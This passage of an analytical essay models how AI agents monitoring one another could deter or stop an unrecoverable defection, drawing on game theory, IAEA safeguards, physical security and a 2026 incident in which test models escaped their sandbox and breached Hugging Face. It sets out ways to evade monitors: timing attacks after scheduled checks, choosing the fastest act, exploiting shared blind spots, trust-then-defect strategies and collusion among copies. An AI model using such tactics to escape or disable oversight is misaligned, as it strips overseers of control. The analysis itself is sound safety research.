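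Making the ruin worse doesn't help deter defection. If C is 1,000, the first threshold is still 2 and the second rises to 1,002, so the region between them gets wider.

A player that thinks itself safer than its rival has an even stronger incentive to deploy first. Suppose it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 50% and its rival's at 40%. Deploying first would lower the chance of ruin by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 when C is 100. That is more than the investment of 1, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, and a larger C would strengthen that incentive.

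The weak point is that comparing leading with following assumes that if a player doesn't deploy, its rival will. If holding back might mean that nobody deploys, the player should compare leading with 0, and the threshold is 102. Tan gets the same formula for a nuclear standoff because waiting there preserves the status quo. In that case, a is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. He treats the AGI race as different because it is already under way and the rival accelerates by default.

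In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each of two countries chooses before the race begins whether to take a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. Accelerating improves a country's chance of finishing first, but if either country accelerates, the added risk lowers both countries' payoffs.

Suppose finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2. Two countries have equal chances if both accelerate or both are cautious, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of finishing first. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4. If the shared loss is more than 2.4, a country that expects its rival to be cautious does best by being cautious too, so mutual restraint is stable.

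Mutual acceleration is also stable. If one country accelerates, the shared cost arrives whatever the other does, and the other only lowers its own chance of finishing first by slowing down. The shared cost therefore cancels out of the decision, as in Tan's analysis, but this model also contains the peaceful outcome. The two analyses differ more over what a player should expect from its rival than over the mathematics.

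*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about the choice of whether to build superintelligence at all. A 10% chance of ruin is enough to make mutual restraint stable if ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, but a 50% chance is needed if the two are equally large. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

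The reply seems to describe the five agents better as long as all of them are cooperating. If A does nothing, there will probably be no attack, so the prospect of shared ruin can deter A from attacking. Monitoring helps by showing A that no other agent is preparing an attack. Once A believes that another agent will attack anyway, it is in Tan's race, and the prospect of ruin no longer deters it.

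The reply also assumes that the players agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assign the same value to the shared cost, and they acknowledge that different perceptions could change the outcome. In the example, a country that put the cost at 1 would accelerate even against a cautious rival. The other country would expect this and accelerate too, however high its own estimate.

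Their report also models a repeated game in which the threat of punishment regains some of its deterrent effect. In each round, the countries choose whether to accelerate, and AGI may arrive, which ends the game. Until then, both earn returns from ordinary progress. If one country accelerates, the other can respond by accelerating permanently, which lowers those returns for both. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the countries can expect many rounds of lower returns after a defection. This threat can sustain restraint even if the shared harm alone would not.

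If the advantage from accelerating alone stays at 2.4 but the shared cost falls to 1, a country making a single choice would accelerate. In this example, the returns in each round are the payoffs of the skimming game: 3 each if both are cautious, 5 for accelerating alone and 1 each if both accelerate. The threat of later punishment works when the chance of AGI is 10% per round, but not when it is 90%, because the game will then probably end before the punishment starts. So if an unrecoverable defection takes a long time to prepare, others can still punish it during the preparation, but only if they notice it and the game is not close to ending.

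### How rare failures accumulate

Some agents will attempt to defect despite the threat of punishment, because of a fault, a misjudgement or indifference to the penalty. When defection is unrecoverable, interdiction has to stop every one of these attempts.

Suppose 1,000 agents operate for a century, which makes 100,000 agent-years, and there is one attempt per 10,000 agent-years. That gives ten attempts on average. If the monitors stop 99% of them, the average number that get through is 0.1, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of attempts, but the arithmetic shows how much the size of the population matters:

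| Agents | Attempts expected in a century | Chance of a loss if monitors stop 99% | Interdiction needed for a 1% chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 63% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.9999% |

These requirements are much stricter than the ones for deterrence. With a prize of 21 a day, stopping 90% of attempts is enough to deter a calculating agent. But if the other kinds of agent still make ten attempts in a century, a monitor that stops 90% of them leaves a 63% chance of a loss.

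Cutting the number of attempts reduces the risk as much as cutting the failure rate of interdiction by the same factor. With 1,000 agents, cutting the attempts from ten to one would reduce the chance of a loss from 9.5% to about 1%, and so would raising the success rate of interdiction from 99% to 99.9%.

The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they may not be. If the 1% failure rate means a 1% chance that the monitors have a blind spot that lets every attempt succeed, and they otherwise stop every attempt, then the chance of losing everything in the century is only about 1%, however many attempts there are. But agents that learn from one another's failed attempts could find a gap sooner than the average failure rate suggests. The monitors can also learn from those failures, but not from an attempt that succeeds.

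## Whether detection comes before the damage is complete

Whether the other agents can reach x*, the required interdiction probability, depends mostly on how fast they are compared with A.

### The chance of stopping an attempt in time

Suppose A starts disabling the other four agents at noon, and that until they notice, every minute brings the same chance of noticing. Let λ be the rate at which they notice. If λ is 1 per hour, they take an hour on average, though sometimes much less or much more. The chance that they still haven't noticed after t hours is e^(−λt). They also need the response time r to cut A off, so they must notice within the first D − r hours, where D is the damage time. The interdiction probability is therefore

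x = 1 − e^(−λ(D − r)) if D is greater than r, and 0 otherwise.

The table gives some illustrative values.

| Damage time, D | λ = 1 per hour, r = 30 minutes | λ = 2 per hour, r = 30 minutes | λ = 1 per hour, r = 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 97% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 39% | 63% | 53% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 0% | 22% |

Doubling the detection rate raises the chance of stopping a defection that takes an hour only from 39% to 63%. It doesn't help against one that takes half an hour, because the response alone takes that long. A faster response gives the monitors some chance of stopping either.

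Monitors that are fast enough on average can still fail often. If the time available, D − r, equals the average detection time, x is only 63%. An x of 90%, which is enough to deter A from a prize of 21 units a day, requires λ(D − r) to be at least 2.3, so the time available must be at least 2.3 times the average detection time. The prize of 201 needs 99%, which raises the multiple to 4.6. Even the 99.9999% needed for a population of a million agents requires a multiple of only 13.8, so slow acts ought to be very easy to stop.

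I would be too optimistic, however, to assume that the tenth hour of an attack is as likely to reveal it as the first.

An attack that has gone unnoticed for nine hours may be of a kind the monitors can't see. If one attack in ten is invisible to them, they can catch at most 90% of attacks before the damage is complete, however long the attacks take.

### How often the monitors look

Many monitors check only at intervals. Suppose B checks on A once an hour, recognizes any attack it sees and needs 30 minutes to respond. If A starts a one-hour attack at a random moment, B stops it half the time. If A knows the schedule, it can start just after a check, and B will always be too late.

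In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) compare such schedules for fleets of AI agents. By their formulas, five monitors that each check once an hour leave A unwatched for 60 minutes at a time if they all check at the same moment. If they take turns, the longest gap is 12 minutes, but A can still predict it. Nagaraj and Lee recommend taking turns and making each check at a random moment within its slot. The longest gap is then at most 24 minutes, and A doesn't know when it will come.

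If the evidence is weak, a monitor may need more than one check to detect a defection. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, a trading agent's borrowing is drifting toward a limit that it will reach in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second, with a false-alarm level of 1 in 1,000, needs about 35 checks on average to be sure enough. The checks take 3.5 seconds and the reaction takes another 0.05 seconds, which is fast enough. With a check every 30 seconds, the same 35 checks would take more than 17 minutes.

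If the monitor accepted a false-alarm level of 1 in 10, the same formula would require only about 12 checks. This may be a good trade when the response is a brief pause, since a wrongly suspected agent can resume its work afterwards, but it is a bad one when the response is permanent.

What the monitors look at also matters. An attempted command can show up at the next check, but its effects may take time to build up. Any control that limits the effects also makes them harder to see, so Nagaraj and Lee favor logging what an agent attempts.

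### Timeliness in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this timing problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons and aims to deter them "through the risk of early detection". To judge what counts as early, it estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. It plans how often to inspect using a detection time, which is the time available for noticing a step toward a bomb.

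Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared the conversion times with the agency's goals for detecting a diversion.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
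| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the goal for detection time was at least three times the conversion time. Suppose inspectors come every 30 days and always notice missing metal. If a state diverts some on a random day and needs ten days to convert it, the inspectors notice in time in only a third of cases. A state that knows the inspection dates can always finish the conversion before the next inspection.

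Cochran considered 7 to 10 days realistic, because he estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thought this was too little time for the response. The agency's staff would have to report to its Board of Governors, and the board to the UN Security Council, before diplomatic pressure could even begin. If he is right, r is longer than D, and no frequency of inspection would let diplomacy stop the conversion of metal in time. (The agency now plans its inspections state by state, so the 2005 goals may not describe its current practice.)

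The IAEA bases its conversion times on the cautious assumption that the state has already built its facilities, rehearsed the process with dummy parts and finished the rest of the bomb. Agent A could likewise prepare an attack in private, so the other agents should measure D from the first step they could observe and assume that A has already completed all earlier preparations.

Slow diversions can also be hard to stop. Cochran describes a small plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel contains about 800 kilograms of plutonium, and the plant's accounts are typically off by 0.5% to 1%. That is 4 to 8 kilograms a year, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a possible bomb. A state could take that much over a year without the loss showing in the accounts. In the formula, D is long but λ is close to zero.

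### Physical protection and the critical detection point

Engineers who protect buildings from intruders face the same problem on a scale of seconds. *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption; Bennett, 1977) divides an intrusion into steps and estimates the probability of interruption, the chance that guards arrive before the intruder finishes.

*Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise from Sandia National Laboratories, applies EASI to an intrusion at a reactor site. The table shows the chance of detection at each step and the average time the intruder still needs after it.

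| Step | Chance of detection | Seconds still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 310 |
| 2 | 1% | 186 |
| 3 | 1% | 176 |
| 4 | 80% | 164 |
| 5 | 80% | 104 |
| 6 | 1% | 90 |
| 7 | 95% | 45 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 |

The guards take 146 seconds on average to arrive. An alarm at step 4 leaves them 164 seconds before the intruder finishes, and an alarm at step 5 leaves only 104. Step 4 is therefore the critical detection point, the last step at which an alarm normally brings the guards in time. Detection is certain by step 8, but the intruder has finished by then.

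Most of the probability of interruption comes from step 4. The intruder has a 97% chance of getting that far unnoticed. The sensors then detect the intruder with a probability of 80%, and the alarm reaches the guards with a probability of 97%. The guards have 18 seconds to spare on average, but the times vary so much (the standard deviation of this margin is about 51 seconds) that they arrive in time only about 64% of the time. Multiplying these gives

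0.97 × 0.80 × 0.97 × 0.64 ≈ 0.48.

Alarms at the other steps add about 0.06, mostly through early detections and unusually fast responses. The total is 0.54, the figure in the exercise. The site detects every intruder who completes the path but interrupts only about half of them.

In the exercise, cutting the guards' response time from 146 seconds to 90 raises the probability to 0.88 and makes step 5 the critical point. Adding two minutes of delay at the target then raises the probability to 0.99 and moves the critical point to step 7. Adding a sensor to the inner fence after that leaves the probability at 0.99.

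These figures cover a single path, and an intruder may choose another. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, a later training tool, therefore searches for the path with the lowest probability of interruption.

Also, interruption means only that the guards arrive in time. To find how well a site is protected, engineers multiply the probability of interruption by the chance that the guards then defeat the intruder. For the five agents, x must likewise include the chance that cutting off A's access works. If the others respond in time in 88% of cases and the cutoff works in 90% of those, x is about 79%.

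### Timelines from 2026

An incident in July 2026 shows how long detection can take with real AI agents. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to find and exploit software flaws when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from Fortune (2026) and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

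| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9 | The models begin the attack |
| July 13 | The attack ends |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses that autonomous AI agents attacked it |
| July 19 | OpenAI identifies related activity in its own systems and starts revoking credentials |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and realizes that its models caused the breach |

The models took less than 13 hours to gain administrative control of several Hugging Face computing clusters. OpenAI identified the related activity about ten days after the attack began and six days after it ended. If ten days were the average detection time, x for a 13-hour act would be about 5%, even with an instant response. A single incident can't establish an average, and this one was not an unrecoverable defection. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences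 were limited.

There had been earlier signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May its agents used a piece of software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised the software, causing an outage.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own models. It had reported the breach to the police without knowing who was responsible, and by July 20 it had already revoked the credentials OpenAI was calling about. This partly supports mutual monitoring, since a victim may notice an attack sooner than the attacker's own developer. But the two companies did not connect their evidence until a week after the attack had ended.

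Fortune reported that the models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. At that pace, they would take roughly 2,000 actions in 13 hours. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the attack, defenders would have about an 86% chance of detecting it in that time. However, Hugging Face noted that AI agents also give defenders more evidence to interpret, so a useful alarm may be harder to pick out.

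Other incidents leave much less time. Cursor wiped a database in nine seconds. To stop 90% of acts that fast, a monitor that takes one second to respond would have to detect them within 3.5 seconds on average.

### Acts that take no time

Some acts may leave no time for detection before the damage is complete, and Nagaraj and Lee give the examples of executing a trade and sending a payment. They prove that no runtime policy (a way of monitoring and intervening while the agents are running) changes the probability of such an irreversible event.

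Suppose such an event happens at random, on average once in 1,000 days. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.365), or about 31%. In the model, this chance doesn't depend on the number of monitors, how often they look or how much power they have to intervene. Only removing the act from the agents' reach, or making it rarer in advance, lowers the chance.

Nagaraj and Lee state openly that this result depends on the assumption that nobody can intercept the act. In their model the act takes no time, so D is 0 and x must be 0 too. They also state their assumptions that the act's rate depends only on what the agents are able to do, and that interventions can't change this rate or keep an agent from going bad. Their simulations give the same probability under every monitoring policy because they drew the time of the catastrophe without reference to the monitors, so the simulations are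 not independent evidence for the result.

Monitoring can help again if the act takes some time. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the event is then partly controllable, and more so the longer it lasts beyond the time needed for detection and response. With λ at 1 per hour and r at half an hour, stretching an instant act to four hours raises x from 0 to 97%. They classify such a delay as prevention because someone must build it in beforehand. But a delay achieves little unless someone is watching during it, because if λ is 0, x is 0 however long the act takes.

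Monitoring could also help with an instant act if the agent gives warning. Suppose half of these events come from agents that first commit a smaller, detectable breach, and the monitors suspend those agents in time. The rate then halves, and the chance of an event within a year falls from 31% to about 17%. The assumption that interventions can't affect the rate excludes this, and it also excludes deterrence, because an agent in this part of the model doesn't weigh the chance of being stopped.

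### Why better detection can favor faster acts

Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker that chooses how to divide a fixed amount of effort between acts that the monitors can detect and irreversible acts that they can't. They find that better detection can make irreversible harm worse, because the attacker gains less from the detectable acts and shifts effort to the irreversible ones.

The table applies their formula to invented numbers. Both kinds of act start out equally rewarding, and harm grows with the square root of effort. Each unit of spending on detection cuts the return on detectable acts by about 63%.

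| Spending on detection | Effort on irreversible acts | Harm from detectable acts | Harm from irreversible acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Total harm falls from about 1.41 to 1.01, so the spending looks worthwhile if all harm counts equally. But irreversible harm rises by 40%, and if it counts five times as much as reversible harm, the weighted total rises from about 4.2 to 5.0. Nagaraj and Lee find that a defender who must split a fixed budget between detection and prevention should spend nothing on detection once the attacker is capable enough.

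These conclusions depend on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker always uses all its effort, though a real one might give up if its easier options were no longer worthwhile. The second is that detection has no effect on irreversible acts. If those acts take long enough for the monitors to interrupt some of them, better detection makes them less rewarding too, and the attacker has less reason to switch to them.

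The attacker's ability to switch methods still matters for the five agents. Suppose A knows three ways to disable the others, all with the same prize, which take four hours, one hour and half an hour. With λ at 1 per hour and r at half an hour, the others would stop them with probabilities of 97%, 39% and 0%, so A will choose the half-hour method. Doubling λ raises the first two probabilities but doesn't change A's choice. The fastest unrecoverable act available to A therefore determines x, unless a slower one is even harder to detect, like the gradual diversion of plutonium.

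Nagaraj and Lee describe another act that monitors might miss however fast they work. If every monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations but none checks their targets, the agent could switch from scratch files to the main code without raising the count. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not help.

If the acts offer A different gains, the other agents must compare their chance of stopping each act with that act's own x*, the minimum chance needed to deter it. A four-hour act that brings A 21 units a day has an x* of 90%, so a 97% chance of being stopped deters A. A one-hour act that brings only 5 units a day has an x* of 50%, so a 39% chance does not deter A. A might therefore refrain from the larger attack and still attempt the smaller one.

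A's options can also change. If A discovers a way to disable the others in ten minutes, x falls to zero that day, even if the monitors are as fast and attentive as before. To know whether they can still deter A, the others have to track what it can do as well as what it is doing.

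## Whether the monitors will watch, report and act

The interdiction probabilities so far depend on how fast the monitors are and how well they can see. They also assume that the monitors are watching. Watching takes processor time that B could use for its own work, and an agent that has never seen an attack has little reason to expect one.

### The inspection game

The standard model of this choice is the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes it in full. A citizen decides whether to commit a crime, and an inspector decides whether to inspect. If the inspector always inspects, the citizen obeys the law, and inspecting is wasted effort. If the inspector stops, the citizen does better by committing the crime. In the only equilibrium, each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other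 indifferent between its two options.

Suppose that watching A for a day lowers B's payoff by 1, that B stops any attempt made while it watches, and that stopping one prevents a loss of 1,000. B is then indifferent between watching and not watching when A attempts to disable the others on 0.1% of days. If A's payoffs are 3 for cooperating, 5 for a successful attempt and 1 for a failed one, A is indifferent between cooperating and making an attempt when B watches on half of days (x* = 0.5). At these rates, an attempt succeeds on 0.05% of days. If a new agent with the same options replaces any that B catches, the chance of at least one success over 1,000 days is 1 − 0.9995^1,000, or about 39%.

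B can't deter A completely, because it would then have no reason to watch. Heavier penalties don't help either, because in equilibrium each agent's behavior depends only on the other's payoffs. If A's payoff from failure drops from 1 to −5 a day, A still attempts on 0.1% of days, but x*, the share of days B watches, falls to 0.2. The chance of a loss over 1,000 days then rises from 39% to 55%. Reducing the burden of watching does help. If watching lowered B's payoff by only 0.1 a day, and A's payoff from failure were still 1, A would attempt on only 0.01% of days and the chance of a loss would fall to about 5%.

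Adding monitors can make a loss more likely. Suppose B, C, D and E would each lose 1,000 if A succeeded, and one watcher is enough to stop it. Each would rather let the others watch. If all four behave alike, each watches on about 16% of days. At least one of them is still watching on half the days, but any one agent's watching makes a difference only when the other three aren't watching. A's attempts rise to about 0.17% of days, and the chance of a loss rises to 57%. Making B alone responsible for watching brings that chance back down to 39%.

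B would do better still if it could commit to watching on a random 51% of days. That would deter a calculating A entirely, and B would lose an average of 0.51 units a day by watching. In the equilibrium without commitment, B loses an average of 1 unit a day, through either watching or the damage. The commitment is hard to keep because B gains on any given day by skipping the check. An operator could program B to watch at random and leave it no choice, which is harder to do with a human inspector, but somebody would then have to make sure that B kept running the program.

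Real agents may never settle into the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate populations whose members copy more successful peers. In large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles. In small ones, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and high penalties then tend to wipe out crime. But when inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the outcome depends on the starting crime rate instead of the penalty. If crime starts below the level that makes inspection worthwhile, everyone ends up a criminal, because the inspectors catch too little crime and stop inspecting, and nobody in the model can copy a strategy that has died out. A well-behaved society of AI agents with few monitors would start below that level, so it would need someone outside the game who could order inspections to resume.

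Developers may run into the same instability when they train AI monitors. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) modeled one AI that solves problems and another that audits it, and found no stable equilibrium under fixed rewards. They therefore used a controller to adjust both agents' rewards as the agents' behavior changed. With a small coding model, this reduced made-up answers by up to 52%. But the controller learns partly from errors that the auditor missed, and an unrecoverable defection would leave no time to learn from such an error.

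### Trust as reduced monitoring

People spend less effort watching those they trust because of past good behavior. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring and tests it in simulated repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. An agent using the trusting strategy checks its partner every round at first, and each check reduces its payoff. Once the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the agent checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches a defection, it goes back to checking every round.

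Adding trust-based strategies to the population increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at every monitoring cost that Perret and colleagues tried. Trusting agents spent less on monitoring. They also avoided some feuds because they never noticed many of their partners' accidental defections. But the increase in cooperation was smaller when agents checked trusted partners only 4% of the time.

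The population also included agents that cooperated until their partners trusted them and then defected for good. Perret and colleagues compare these to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. Against a partner that checks a quarter of the time, such an agent defects about four times on average before the partner reacts. A victim of skimming can absorb four losses, but if the first defection disables the victim, there is a 75% chance that no one is checking when it happens. To deter an agent whose x* is 0.5, the others must always check at least half the time, however good its record.

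Partial checks have the same limitation. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), checking one randomly chosen claim in an AI agent's report kept the agent about as honest as checking all four. An agent that expects to file many reports has reason to fear even a light check. But a monitor that inspects a random quarter of commands lets three out of four shutdown commands through.

### Who checks the monitors

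In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman found a way to pay monitors so that they keep working when nothing is going wrong and nobody else can see their effort. In his example, a restaurant owner hires an employee to check the till against the bills every night. If the owner pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, the employee can report one without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way, and a flat wage gives the employee no reason to count.

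In Rahman's solution, the owner secretly takes money from the till on some nights and pays the employee only if his report matches what she did, so he has to count the money to know what to report. Airport security agencies similarly superimpose images of bombs on X-ray screens, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand them in.

The rarer the tests, the more a monitor's pay must depend on reporting each one correctly. In Rahman's worked example, watching costs the monitor 1. If tests come on one day in a hundred, the monitor gets 100 for correctly reporting a test and about 1.01 for correctly reporting a normal day. A monitor that never looks and always reports a normal day earns 1 on average. One that watches earns 2 on average, which leaves 1 after the cost of watching. The two choices are therefore equally good for the monitor,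 and slightly higher payments would make watching better.

Secret tests remove the paradox of the inspection game, where B watched only because A sometimes attacked. If the penalty for missing a test is 1,000, testing B on just over 0.1% of days is enough to make it watch every day, even if A never attacks. A missed test harms only B. The test could be a shutdown command that looks real but has no effect.

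Rahman shows that this doesn't require an endless chain of monitors, each checking the previous one for shortcuts. If B's shortcut produces the same reports as careful watching whatever A does, it catches A just as well, so nobody needs to prevent it. The right test can expose any other shortcut, because its reports would sometimes differ from those of careful watching. For the five agents, that test has to resemble the attack A would actually make, which is hard to arrange if nobody has thought of that attack yet.

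The scheme also needs someone other than the monitor to set the tests and pay the rewards. Rahman acknowledges that the scheme is vulnerable to collusion, because the person who carries out a test could tell the monitor about it.

Agents without an outside operator could test one another. *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 2002) describes a scheme that divides time into blocks of K periods. In a version for the five agents, A would secretly pick a day in each block to change its routine in some harmless way, and B would secretly pick a day to watch. At the end of the block, both announce their days and what they did or saw. If the announcements conflict, either A or B has cheated. The others can't tell which, so they punish both and give A a new monitor. If either agent cheats, there is at least a 1/K chance that the announcements will conflict,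 which is enough to deter cheating if the agents are patient.

*Communication in repeated games with private monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 1996) shows that patient players can sustain cooperation through public reports if at least two others observe each player. With only one observer, the group may have just that observer's word against the player's. A second observer helps the group decide whom to believe, because a false report by the first will contradict the second's.

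Neither result directly shows how to deter an unrecoverable defection, because both rely on later punishment, and a monitor that watches one day in ten stops at most 10% of attempts. But neglecting to watch is an ordinary defection, and as long as A has not yet attacked, the others can still punish B for it. Suppose B saves 1 unit by skipping a day, and the others cut B's income by 2 units a day forever if they discover the neglect. With δ = 0.99, that punishment reduces B's discounted income by 198 units, so a daily chance of discovery of about 0.5% is enough to keep B watching. Patience doesn't deter A from disabling the others, but it makes B more willing to keep watching, which can deter A.

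### Reporting when the culprit can retaliate

B may watch A carefully and still not report what it sees. If an operator investigates A only when B reports it, A can infer from an investigation that B informed on it, and can threaten to retaliate. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, model this problem with a principal, an agent and a monitor. They propose making interventions a less reliable sign of what the monitor said. For example, the operator could sometimes investigate A without a report.

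To guard against an unrecoverable act, the operator should add unprompted investigations but not ignore any reports, because every ignored report lowers x. Acting quickly on a report also protects B, since A can't do much to B if it loses its access within seconds, but could retaliate if the decision takes a week. Acting on a report carries the same risk as making it, so if any of the four could cut A off, each may prefer that another do it.

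### Shared blind spots

Even honest and hard-working monitors may all miss the same thing. Suppose every monitor misses the same fraction b of acts and catches each of the rest with an independent probability d. The chance that all n monitors miss an act is

b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n.

The table uses b = 5% and d = 50%. For comparison, the last column assumes that each monitor catches the same share of acts overall (47.5%) but that the monitors fail independently.

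| Monitors | Acts missed with a shared blind spot | Acts missed if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Ninety more monitors of the same kind would reduce the 5.1% only to 5.0%, but adding one of a different kind would halve the 5.1% if it had a 50% chance of catching any act, including those in the blind spot.

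The 5.1% applies to acts that occur at random, such as accidents. An agent that knows about the blind spot will choose an act inside it, which makes x zero. If A is a copy of the same model as its monitors, it may well know about the blind spot, because it can find out what they would miss by examining itself.

### Would rival AIs expose one another or combine?

So far the monitors have been unwilling to make the effort, afraid to act, or unable to see what A was doing, but they have not colluded with A. Writers who disagree about mutual monitoring among AIs mostly disagree about whether the monitors would eventually collude with the agents they watch.

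Brin, who proposes rewarding AIs for exposing their rivals, thinks that rivalry requires separate identities. A corporation's obedient tools, or copies of one endlessly spreading program, have no rivals to expose. He would reward informers with memory, processor space or access to resources in the physical world. AIs that grew large and behaved well could reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that none outgrew the competition. He draws on markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, where rivals compete under rules. He concedes that some AIs will cheat. In the description of his book *AiLIEN MINDS*, he is skeptical of simply teaching AIs ethical values, because their training data contains so many counterexamples.

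Others compare mutual monitoring to an immune system. The *AI Immune System (AIS)* project, which draws on a 2025 manifesto by Hiroshi Yamakawa, aims to have AIs watch one another continuously and neutralize dangerous behavior within 15 to 30 seconds. Supporters accept that monitoring will never be perfect, but they point out that the body's defenses also miss some infections and nobody would survive long without them. They argue that a rogue AI would have to fool many watchers at once, and that the healthy majority would catch any watcher that went bad. Some add that AIs have less reason to fight than animals do, because they can share knowledge without losing it.

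The comparison with an immune system makes a good case for having monitors, but a weaker one for relying on them. A body usually recovers from the infections it fails to stop early, and its immune system learns from them, but an unrecoverable defection allows no such recovery. Monitors built on the same model may also share blind spots, so that fooling ten is hardly more difficult than fooling one. Sharing knowledge freely doesn't remove A's motive either, because A wants processor time, and the others lose whatever A takes. An act like Cursor's nine-second database wipe would also be over before monitors that take 15 seconds could respond.

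Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, expect AIs that monitor one another to join forces. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they imagine a few children ruling a city of sociopaths. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the temptation to join forces to be greatest in what repeated games call the last round, when AIs are about to finish helping humans build a superintelligence that serves human goals. AIs with other goals would never get another chance. They also note that models can already send one another secret messages, even when developers trained them separately.

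The example of the five agents illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose A, B and C plot to disable D and E and split the daily output of 15, so that each plotter gets 5 a day instead of 3. An operator with a reward fund of 6 a day offers all of it to the first agent that exposes a plot. If the plot succeeds, the plotters will also seize the fund, and each will get 7. But a plotter that informs gets 3 + 6 = 9, so informing is the better choice, and each plotter has reason to distrust the other two. If the agents are strong enough to take the fund before the operator can pay, the informer doesn't get the 6, and staying loyal to the plot is the better choice.

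Brin's proposal therefore assumes that the rewards stay out of the AIs' reach, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume that AIs will eventually be able to reach them. Both assumptions could be right for AIs at different levels of ability. The proposal to treat monitoring as an immune system assumes that only a minority of the watchers will ever take part in a plot.

Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume that the plotters can trust one another. Once D and E are gone, A could disable B and C and take all 15, and B and C can foresee this. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they suggest that AIs might jointly build a successor that represents all their goals, or merge their minds. Either would remove the reason to betray a partner. Nobody has shown that AIs can do this reliably, but a group that relies on plotters to betray one another assumes that they can't.

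### Which remedies for human collusion carry over

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) surveys which of the methods governments have long used to break up cartels might transfer to AI agents. The survey addresses ordinary collusion such as price fixing, so some of the remedies work less well against a plot that needs to succeed only once.

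Leniency for informers transfers best to AI agents, because it can expose a plot before anyone carries it out. Competition authorities often give immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, which is how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Larger plots are more likely to leak. If each plotter has an independent 10% chance of informing, the chance of a leak is 27% with three plotters and 65% with ten. If the plotters are identical copies that all make the same decision, the chance stays at 10%. Leniency does not help against an agent that acts alone.

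Idowu and colleagues warn that AI agents might also file false reports against competitors or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An operator would need to check reports before paying but could suspend the accused agent in the meantime.

Fines and bans can punish failed plots only if the offender can't come back under another name. A developer could change a banned model by 1% and release it as a new one. The ban then wouldn't punish the agent, which could keep trying as if the others had only blocked its commands.

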